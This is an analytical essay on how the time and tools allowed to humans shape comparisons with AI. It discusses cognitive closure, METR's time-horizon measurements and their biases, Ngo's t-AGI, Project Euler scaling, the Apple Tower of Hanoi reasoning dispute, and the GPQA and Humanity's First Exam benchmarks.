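Even unlimited time might not be enough for people to understand everything. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, David Deutsch replies that computers can make up for a lack of speed or memory. If Rees means that no such help would be enough, Deutsch thinks his claim is no better than an appeal to the supernatural, because it implies that the world cannot be explained.

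Deutsch also argued to Patel that if extraterrestrials had a special piece of brain that let them form concepts we cannot, it would still be connected to the rest of the brain by electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device that computed the same signals could therefore do the same job in a human head. Deutsch even guesses that an ape could be turned into a person in this way, through changes to its neurons, though he thinks doing so would be highly immoral.

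The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that theory. A dog is closed to the properties of electrons, and McGinn thinks humans are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness. Closer to Truth's *McGinn’s Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary that McGinn approved in June 2026, distinguishes objective from subjective difficulty. Consciousness might be quite simple biologically even if humans could never understand it.

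McGinn's view is awkward for Deutsch because McGinn says that a natural explanation exists but humans cannot reach it. A fact that humans cannot explain need not be supernatural, just as electrons are not supernatural even though dogs cannot explain them. Deutsch's argument about brain hardware avoids this problem but extends the meaning of "human". One participant in the online discussion accepts that a future self with enough additions to the brain could understand anything. That self might still be unable to explain it to the present one, just as an adult cannot explain semiconductor physics to a kindergartner, although the child could learn every logical operation involved.

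McGinn's own argument also has a gap. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that "understanding" can mean having an accurate theory or grasping a theory intuitively, and that people can do either without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy is fairly easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics lets physicists predict the behaviour of particles accurately, although perhaps nobody can picture how a particle could be in two places at once. McGinn claims that people can never arrive at the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that the problem bewilders us. Vlerick and Boudry think this shows at most that we might fail to grasp the theory intuitively if we had it.

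They do not claim to have shown that the human mind can understand everything. In another paper, Boudry and Vlerick go further and conclude that there is no good reason to suspect an "outer wall" of human comprehension, partly because scientists can stretch their intuitions by combining different ways of thinking. They may be right, but the history of science includes only ideas that people eventually had, so it is weak evidence about ideas that people could never have.

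Trying every text gives an odd answer to McGinn. If a true theory of consciousness can be written in English, it is among those texts, and nothing about the human brain stops a person from writing it out. But they would have no way of recognising it. In mathematics, a mechanical check can identify a correct proof, even one that nobody can follow, but there is no such check for a theory of consciousness. Unlimited time therefore guarantees much more in mathematics than in philosophy.

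### Dogs at high speed

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that time could make up for every difference between minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", which involves more than speed. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He evidently thought not, though he allowed that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the answer.

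In a mailing-list post titled *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) argued that anyone of normal intelligence could act as a universal machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. He then proposed training twenty poodles to perform the basic operations of a computer. Coloured lights would tell a dog what to do, and it would answer by pushing with a paw. Scientists would then copy the dogs' brains into an enormous computer, where the copies would run up and down a virtual tape and follow the instructions written on it. Bored dogs make mistakes, but all twenty would not get bored at the same moment, so the majority's answer would count as the output. Any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock. If the instructions described a general method for intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius, the group would perform like a genius without any dog's brain being rewired.

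Vinge's and Bostrom's views are compatible, because Vinge's dog spends its thousand years thinking dog thoughts, while Bostrom's dogs carry out a program that somebody else wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky made much the same point within hours, in *Re: Genius dogs* (Yudkowsky, 1997). He wrote that a sped-up brain qualifies if intelligence means the amount of computing, but not if it means what he called "smartness".

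The universality argument establishes only that humans could have found a proof by following a program, and by the same standard Bostrom's poodles could have too. People who say that humans could have found a proof usually mean that mathematicians would have found it by thinking about mathematics. A person can, however, invent the method of trying every text, or a better one, and decide to follow it, whereas the poodles need humans to supply the program and the training.

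In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expanded Vinge's distinction into three kinds of superintelligence. Sotala summarises them in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*: a speed superintelligence thinks faster than humans, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform anything that exists today, and a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. One of Bostrom's examples of a difference in quality is that animals do not acquire human abilities even when people train them intensively, so extra time and teaching evidently do not remove every difference between minds.

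Bostrom also separated what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first creating another kind of mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, the three kinds are good at different tasks but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. Humans might have that reach too, if they can build a machine to do the task. Even so, a fast mind is not the same as a better one. A transhumanist *FAQ* on superintelligence repeats the example of the sped-up dog, but says the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence may "not be at all clear-cut".

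### What is feasible in practice?

A claim about what humans can do in practice has to allow an afternoon of arithmetic and rule out 23,000 years of it, but it is hard to say where the line between them falls. The philosopher Michael Dummett's *Wang's Paradox* (1975) discusses this difficulty. Zero is a small number, and if a number is small, so is the next one, so it seems that every number is small. The same reasoning applies to the length of a calculation. Anyone who can complete *n* steps can surely manage one more, so it seems that they can complete any number of steps.

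Dummett argued against strict finitism, the view that mathematics should deal only with numbers and proofs that people could actually write down or take in. A strict finitist needs a collection of feasible numbers that has no largest member, because adding one to a feasible number always gives another, yet includes only numbers far below, say, 10¹⁶⁹⁹. Dummett compared this collection to the heartbeats of his childhood. If he was a child at one heartbeat, he was still a child at the next, yet there were certainly fewer than a billion. He concluded that vague terms like "feasible" and "childhood" are incoherent, and that strict finitism fails because it relies on such terms.

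The logician Harvey Friedman asked Alexander Esenin-Volpin, an extreme finitist, to say where the numbers stop. Friedman began by asking whether 2¹ was real, and Esenin-Volpin said yes almost at once. He said yes to 2² after a slight pause, and to 2³ after a longer one. Friedman soon realised that Esenin-Volpin would always say yes, but would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as long to answer for 2¹⁰⁰ as he had for the first question.

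Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that this distinction matters for old questions about minds. For instance, a book that listed a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to some length would let Searle's room pass for a Chinese speaker, but it would be far too large to fit in the universe. Aaronson thinks we should ask what a program of reasonable size could do, and that showing that some program exists settles very little.

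The definition rules out the blind search, which grows exponentially. But it has two weaknesses as a test of what people can do in practice. First, it describes how the work grows, so it may give the wrong answer for a task of a particular size. With an input of 1,000 characters, a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but needs 10³⁰⁰ steps, while one that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient but needs only one or two. Second, it ignores constant factors. A modern AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the person at the desk performs one every ten seconds, so the chip is 10¹⁶ times faster. In complexity theory both are running the same efficient method, but the arithmetic for a DeepSeek-V3 token takes the chip less than a thousandth of a second and the person 23,000 years.

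Nobody has found a time limit that is neither arbitrary nor vague. A human lifetime is a natural choice, but lifetimes vary, and people can hand unfinished work to their successors. The age of the universe is better defined but far too long. Some philosophers think vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover, and others think claims that use vague words can be partly true. A researcher could not use either view to work out how many months to allow.

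A vague time limit still leaves clear cases on both sides. Someone who would allow people 79 years for a task has no good reason to refuse them 80, but that is no reason to allow 23,000. The exact limit matters only for tasks that take people roughly that long. Many open problems in mathematics may be among them, since a serious attempt can take a month, a decade or most of a career.

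## How human success changes with the time allowed

An evaluator can plot *F*(*t*), the chance that a person finishes within time *t*, instead of choosing one time limit and defending it. The curve shows how soon the chance of success starts to rise and how high it eventually gets, which a success rate at a single limit mixes together.

Suppose that two people, A and B, work on problems of the same kind, and that for each of them

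> *F*(*t*) = *m*(1 − e^(−*t*/*s*)),

where *m* is the share of the problems that the person would ever solve and *s* measures how slowly they work. Let A have *m* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 hour, and let B have *m* = 0.9 and *s* = 5 hours.

| Time allowed per problem | A solves | B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 52% | 30% |
| 8 hours | 60% | 72% |
| 32 hours | 60% | 90% |

A wins the short exam and B wins the long ones. After the first few hours, extra time is worth almost nothing to A.

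In *Ability, Motivation, and Speed* (1937), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined ability as the difficulty at which a person would succeed half the time if they had unlimited time. Harder problems lower *m*, so a person's ability is the difficulty at which *m* falls to 0.5. By this definition, B is more able than A, even though A does better in every two-hour exam.

Thurstone's definition only makes sense if there are problems a person would never solve, however long they had. For someone who tried every possible text in turn, *m* would be 1 for every provable theorem, and their ability would have no limit. So the definition must apply to people who try the usual approaches and eventually run out of ideas. An examiner can't wait for ever to see whether they do, and has to settle for a time after which more time makes little difference.

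### Speed tests and power tests

Psychologists distinguish speed tests from power tests. A pure speed test has questions so easy that everyone would get them all right, but too many to finish in the time allowed, so candidates lose marks only on questions they do not reach. Crossing out every letter *e* on a long page is an example. In a pure power test, the questions get steadily harder and there is no time limit, so candidates lose marks only on questions they cannot answer.

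Most real exams are somewhere in between, and researchers can measure where. In *Impact of Fewer Questions per Section on SAT I Scores* (2004), Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Edward Curley removed questions from some half-hour sections of the SAT, the American college admission test. Cutting a verbal section from 35 questions to 23 gave students about 78 seconds per question instead of 51. The researchers compared how students did on the same 23 questions in both versions. The extra time raised verbal scores by less than 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800. A similar change in mathematics raised scores by less than 30 points. Stronger students gained more, and students who scored 400 or lower gained nothing.

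So the SAT was already a power test for the weakest students, while some of the strongest were still short of time. How much extra time helps depends on who is taking the test, as it does at the Mathematical Olympiad.

### Short and long contests with machines

The time limit can decide whether a person or a machine scores higher. In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published RE-Bench, a set of seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code for a graphics chip run faster. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with thirty-two they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

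The researchers reached thirty-two hours by taking the best result from several separate attempts, not by having one person work for four days. The agents could also divide their hours among many short attempts. The long budget is therefore closer to the case of Tao's team leader, who submits only the best of six solutions, than to a test of what an engineer learns on the fourth day of a job.

People probably no longer lead AI at eight hours on well-defined software tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, looked at 19 software tasks that METR staff estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Unlike RE-Bench, this comparison did not give the model and people equal hours.

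The same question came up earlier in chess. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs on home computers were then rated at about 2,400 to 2,500, a few hundred points below Kasparov. Some people argue that these programs were already superhuman but slow, because with enough time for each move, a home computer would have examined as many positions as Deep Blue did.

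Others point to correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move. They say that people did better against programs in these games than in quick ones, because a strong player considers only a few well-chosen moves. The programs considered nearly every move, so looking one move further ahead multiplied their work many times over. A home computer with 16 megabytes of memory might also have run out of room to store its results, however long it ran.

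The two sides are mostly talking about different contests, one that gives extra time only to the program and one that gives it to both players. A program could win the first and lose the second. If the program has unlimited time, its victory is trivial, because any program that searches every line of play to the end plays perfect chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a machine could search the game tree, but nobody would say that superhuman chess dates from then. "Superhuman but slow" becomes an interesting claim when someone says how slow, for instance a month per move. The argument is then about whether a 1997 program would still have been improving after the first few days.

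### Richard Ngo's t-AGI

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo used human time limits to define degrees of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds. To count as a *t*-AGI, a system has to do better than the majority of human experts at most cognitive tasks when each expert may spend time *t* on the task. A 1-second AGI has to beat people at recognising objects in pictures and saying whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI has to beat them at sitting exams, diagnosing patients and writing short articles, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or making new scientific discoveries. Ngo also extended the definition from single experts to groups.

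The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo mostly ignored how long the AI runs, because he expected that an AI that could do a task would almost always need little compute to do it. When he wrote, he thought that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

A commenter objected that the time limit leaves out what people learned beforehand. The physicist Edward Witten could answer many questions about string theory in one second that no AI of 2023 could answer at all, but only because he had thought about the subject for decades. Ngo replied that it is unfair to pick questions that one expert has already been studying, and that a task requiring a month of original research should count as a one-month task. That seems right, but it only works if the task description states what people know at the start. The commenter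 suggested assuming a person who knows only things that are written in many places on the internet.

Another commenter pointed out that some tasks take much longer than a year. Ngo had said that a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, since longer projects can nearly always be split into parts. But becoming a surgeon is hard to split, because one person has to do all the learning.

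Nobody has compared an AI system with timed experts on "most cognitive tasks". METR has come closest, but on a much narrower range of tasks.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced a measure that METR has updated ever since. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes people three seconds, is to say which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones takes eight hours and consists of making a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster. The measurement has four steps:

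1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. A computer fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
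4. The point where the curve crosses 50 per cent is the agent's time horizon.

The curve has the equation

> *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task for people, *h* is the time horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2 whatever β is.

GPT-5, for example, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time is usually four to six times shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. A ratio of five corresponds to β ≈ 0.86. With that value, GPT-5 should succeed on about 80 per cent of tasks that take people 27 minutes, 67 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

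These are averages, and success rates can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who ran GPT-5 many times and could recognise a correct answer would therefore solve about two-thirds of these tasks, whereas they would solve nearly all of them if every attempt had an even chance of success.

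The time horizon measures task difficulty in units of human time, though people often take it for the length of time that an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks that the agents complete. Unlike *F*(*t*), the time-horizon curve doesn't show how anyone's success changes with a longer deadline. Each task is assigned a single human completion time, and the AI's success changes along the curve because the tasks change.

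The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that took two minutes, but above half an hour the difficulty rose steadily. A model can therefore get from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

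### People who never finish

METR uses only successful attempts to estimate how long a task takes people. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or 51 per cent.

Suppose ten experts attempt the same task. Five finish, after one, two, two, three and four hours, and the other five give up after eight hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is about 2 hours 10 minutes, so this would count as a two-hour task. But only three of the ten experts finished within that time, and it took four hours for half of them to finish. An AI that succeeds half the time has matched the group's success rate over eight hours, but its time horizon would be only about two hours.

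Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who leave a trial early. They know only that each of these patients was alive on a certain date, and they call the observation censored. The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, keeps these patients in the analysis and counts each one as at risk until the day they leave. For the ten experts, this gives an *F*(*t*) of 10 per cent at one hour, 30 per cent at two, 40 per cent at three and 50 per cent from four hours to eight. *F*(*t*) can't be estimated from these data beyond eight hours.

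The method assumes that people who leave early would have done about as well as those who stay. That is doubtful here, since many people presumably give up because they are stuck. A cautious evaluator can instead give a range, with one end assuming that everyone who gave up would never have finished and the other assuming that they were all about to finish.

The bias is probably worse for long tasks. On METR's shortest tasks, which take seconds, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded, so excluding failures hardly matters. On the longer tasks, excluding failures removes almost half the data. This makes long tasks look shorter than they are and tends to understate the time horizons of the strongest models.

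Another error, in the opposite direction, arises because the people METR hires are new to each task, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knows the project is much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict. A two-hour horizon might therefore correspond to roughly seven to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the code well. The people timed may also have had some help from AI, which makes their times harder to interpret.

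### Timing very long tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the task collection from 170 to 228 tasks. As a result, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, then the best model measured, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with an uncertainty range from just under three hours to just over twelve.

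Opus 4.6 followed in February with about 12 hours. Cotra reports that the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks remained that the model could not do. In May METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit for the model. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

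METR then added longer tasks. In the full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A working week falls between Cotra's January guess of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and the revised guess, made in March, of more than 100 hours.

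That week is mostly an estimate, because METR has not timed people on most of the long tasks. In January it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, so if half of the attempts at a month-long task fail, getting ten successful ones would take about twenty attempts, or up to 3,340 hours of skilled labour. By comparison, all of the more than 800 attempts in the original study took a total of 2,529 hours.

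Even with enough money, it would be unclear what counts as one long task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one. Cotra thinks most long software projects may be a bit like this. Debugging one failing test takes an hour and is nearly impossible to share, but people can divide a month-long project into pieces and usually should. If so, an AI that could reliably do two-week tasks might keep making progress on a project of any length, with some copies managing the others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need. Cotra's own best candidate for a task that takes one person a year is a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture.

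Tasks that take people equally long can also differ in whether anyone can check the result. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research and that its staff judged none good enough to use, although Opus 5.5 came close. The investor Ramez Naam calculated from companies' internal data that, on real tasks from the companies' own work, models succeed 80 per cent of the time when the task takes a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher. The week applies to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and mostly automatic marking, and not to a week of an ordinary engineer's job.

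### Do machines fall behind on harder problems?

The defenders of human chess players thought that people search better than computers and so gain more from extra time. At a workshop in September 2025, Timothy Gowers similarly suggested that as proofs get longer, the time needed to find them grows much faster for an AI than for a trained mathematician. If so, an AI could be far quicker on easy problems and still be slower on hard ones.

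Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested a version of this idea on a website where people solve mathematical problems with the help of programming. The site records how soon after publication each user submits the right number. Holmes and Schmitt took 50 recent problems and 3,840 attempts by AI systems, and fitted the equation

> *t*(machine) = *a* × *t*(human)^*b*.

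Machines lose ground to humans as problems get harder if *b* is greater than 1, and gain ground if it is less than 1. The human time is the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times, because slower users may have started late. The machine's time is measured in tokens instead of minutes, including tokens spent on failed attempts. Otherwise a model that guessed a method and gave up at once whenever the guess was wrong would have looked very efficient.

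They found *b* below 1 for 20 of the 25 model configurations with usable data, including the strongest models, contrary to the prediction. For GPT-5.4, *b* was 0.644, meaning the model used only about 4.4 times as many tokens on a problem that took people ten times as long. The five configurations with *b* above 1 were all agents that tried, checked and retried in a longer process, but there was little data on them.

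The fit includes only problems that a model solved at least half the time. Holmes and Schmitt raised and lowered that threshold and still got values below 1 for the three strongest models they checked. But they could not include problems that a model never solved, because the cost of a success would be infinite. So *b* describes how much a model spends on problems it can solve, but doesn't show at what point problems become too hard for it.

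For most models, the success rate fell roughly exponentially with the time a problem took people, as it would if a model had a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. GPT-5.4's success rate halved about every four hours of human time, so it would be about a quarter at eight hours. METR's method gave GPT-5.4 a similar horizon, 4.3 hours, though only three or four of the 50 problems took the fastest people longer than that.

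As problems get harder, an AI can therefore use its effort more and more efficiently compared with people and still fail more and more often. In June, Holmes and Schmitt were puzzled that models with such good scaling had contributed so little to research mathematics. OpenAI's solutions to ten open problems two months later make this less puzzling, but they do not show that Gowers was wrong about how search times grow. Holmes and Schmitt themselves point out a weakness in the test. Suppose a person thinks about a problem for 30 minutes and then programs for two hours, while a model thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15. The model finishes in less than half the time, even though it is slower at the mathematics.

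## Which tools the human may use

Project Euler, the website that Holmes and Schmitt used, lets people write programs to solve its problems. If they had only pen and paper, many of the problems would take them longer than a lifetime, and the AI systems would look superhuman.

### What each tool adds

In the 1640s the mathematician Pierre de Fermat guessed that 2³² + 1, or 4,294,967,297, is prime. He was wrong, and how easily a person can find a divisor depends heavily on their tools.

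The obvious method is to divide by each prime in turn. The first that divides evenly is 641, the 116th prime. Hardly anyone can do 116 divisions of a ten-digit number in their head without losing their place. With pen and paper, a person can write down the intermediate results, and at two minutes per division the job takes about four hours. A calculator cuts each division to perhaps ten seconds and the whole search to about twenty minutes.

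Access to a library can help more than the calculator. Leonhard Euler, who found the divisor in 1732, later proved that any prime that divides this number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 64. Someone who looks that up has only five primes to try (193, 257, 449, 577 and 641), which takes ten minutes with pen and paper.

Someone with a search engine can look up the factors of a number that has already been factored, solving the problem without doing any arithmetic. Ordinary mathematical software also works on numbers that nobody has factored before. It factors the product of two 30-digit primes within minutes, whereas trying every prime in turn would take more than 10²⁷ divisions.

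### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 researchers argued about whether AI models could reason, and much of the argument was really about tools. It centred on a puzzle called the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and *n* disks of different sizes. The disks start on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The method is short:

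1. Move the top *n* − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the other *n* − 1 disks on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 are the same puzzle with one fewer disk. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives *M*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

In the Apple study *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without running a program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks but began to fail at eight. Every model's accuracy fell to about zero beyond some number of disks. Near that point the models also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Telling the models the method made no difference. Shojaee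 and colleagues suggested that the models might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, was written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. It objected that the models had limited room to answer. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, and Apple allowed 64,000. This is a good reason to ignore failures with 13 or more disks, and Apple later removed them. But the list for eight disks needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen suggested that the models chose to stop early, and quoted one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early does not explain the illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues answered that with ten disks, the first mistake typically came within the first hundred or so moves.

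Lawsen was right about another of Apple's puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain restrictions. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Apple dropped the unsolvable cases too, and pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

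Lawsen's most important objection concerned tools. When asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, the same kinds of model usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Writing out the solution itself would have taken about 330,000. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result is unsurprising, since the program is little more than the three steps above.

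Apple's researchers replied that they wanted to test reasoning. A teacher who sets an integral to be done by hand, they wrote, already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. They also noted that the models had probably seen programs for these puzzles in training. That weakens Lawsen's evidence, because a model can recall a textbook program without much reasoning. They then asked how a model that cannot carry out steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. But human programmers regularly write correct programs for tasks they would get wrong by hand, such as listing 1,023 moves.

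Other critics said people would fail too. One, quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing) Model*, thought a human with a few hours would do no better. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who welcomed Apple's results, conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that many people make mistakes with eight disks. But he said we invented computers to do such tedious work reliably. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, he added that we expect calculators not to make arithmetical errors. That is a fair standard for a product, but it no longer compares AI with people.

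Whether people would fail depends on whether they have a real set of disks. Most would soon lose track if they had to keep the position in their heads. With real disks, they can see the position and follow a simple rule. On every other move, they shift the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction and returning to the first peg after the last. In between, they make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. At three seconds per move, eight disks would take 13 minutes and ten would take 51, though neither Apple nor Lawsen timed anyone.

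The models had something like paper, because they could reread what they had written. Even so, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of moves, as it does when people calculate by hand. If a model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each move right, and its mistakes are independent, it would produce a perfect list of moves 73 per cent of the time for five disks, 8 per cent for eight and about once in 30,000 attempts for ten. Accuracy on whole puzzles can therefore collapse even if the model gets no worse at single moves. But a constant error rate does not explain everything Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with twelve.

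Later work showed how much of the problem came from having to write the whole list in one go. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to a model, which saw only what it needed for that move. The models voted on every move until one answer was *k* votes ahead. If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one rival answer, the right one wins with probability

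> 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of solving twenty disks without an error, and a lead of four raises that to about 99 per cent. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, using fairly small models. But people had decided how to divide up the task, and an ordinary program passed the position from one model call to the next, much as the real disks keep track of the position for a human player.

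Pushkin and Abbé found in *LEAD* (2026) that voting worked less well on another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of counters swap places. The o4-mini model got most steps right but a few wrong more than half the time, and on those steps extra votes only confirmed the error. Letting it plan eight moves ahead at difficult steps helped it solve the puzzle with 13 counters on each side in 76 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.2 solved it with 17 on each side, which takes 323 moves, in 80 per cent. Both models had the method in their instructions and no external tools.

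Single answers were still unreliable in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at the fourth level of difficulty in the Tower of Hanoi. All six models are now at least a generation old.

Apple was right on the narrow claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out long solutions in one attempt, even when they had enough room and knew the method. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier now looks weak, because dividing up the task, voting and looking ahead all helped without any change to the models. Lawsen's program shows that the models could state the method, but carrying it out a thousand times is a different skill. The claim that people would fail too is plausible if they work in their heads, but doubtful if they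 have the disks.

### Two exams with opposite rules

In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to be "Google-proof". Other experts in the same field, who had a doctorate or were working towards one, got 65 per cent right. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, even though they could use the whole web except AI assistants and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would have given 25 per cent.

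The web gave these people access to most of the relevant knowledge, but they needed training to know what to look for and to recognise it when they found it. A chemist with the same search engine might have done very well on the chemistry questions. We can conclude from the 34 per cent only that most of the questions were too hard for people with web access, half an hour and a doctorate in another field.

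A popular subset called GPQA Diamond includes only questions that most of the non-experts got wrong, so their low score on it is partly a result of how the researchers chose the questions. The best AI models passed 90 per cent on this subset in late 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach. Its questions are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. People could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but not web search, a calculator, code, a word counter or copy and paste. The models had no search or code execution either.

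The Google researchers started with 315 questions that at least one of five AI models had got wrong at least once. Four people answered each question, and 80.3 per cent of their answers were right, with a median time of 1.5 minutes. The researchers then kept only the questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly, and removed any that were unclear or had faulty answers. People scored 90.8 per cent on the 136 that remained. This selection raised the human score, whereas the selection for GPQA Diamond had lowered it.

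The final exam adds three variants of each question, which makes 544 in all. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 per cent right on a single try, and 12 of the 18 models in the main comparison scored above the people's 90.8 per cent. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in reliability, so they counted how often a model answered all four versions of a question correctly four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 92.4 per cent of the questions. Nobody gave people the same test, but a person with a 90.8 per cent chance of being right on each of 16 independent attempts would get all 16 right only about 21 per cent of the time, though real people's mistakes would not be independent.

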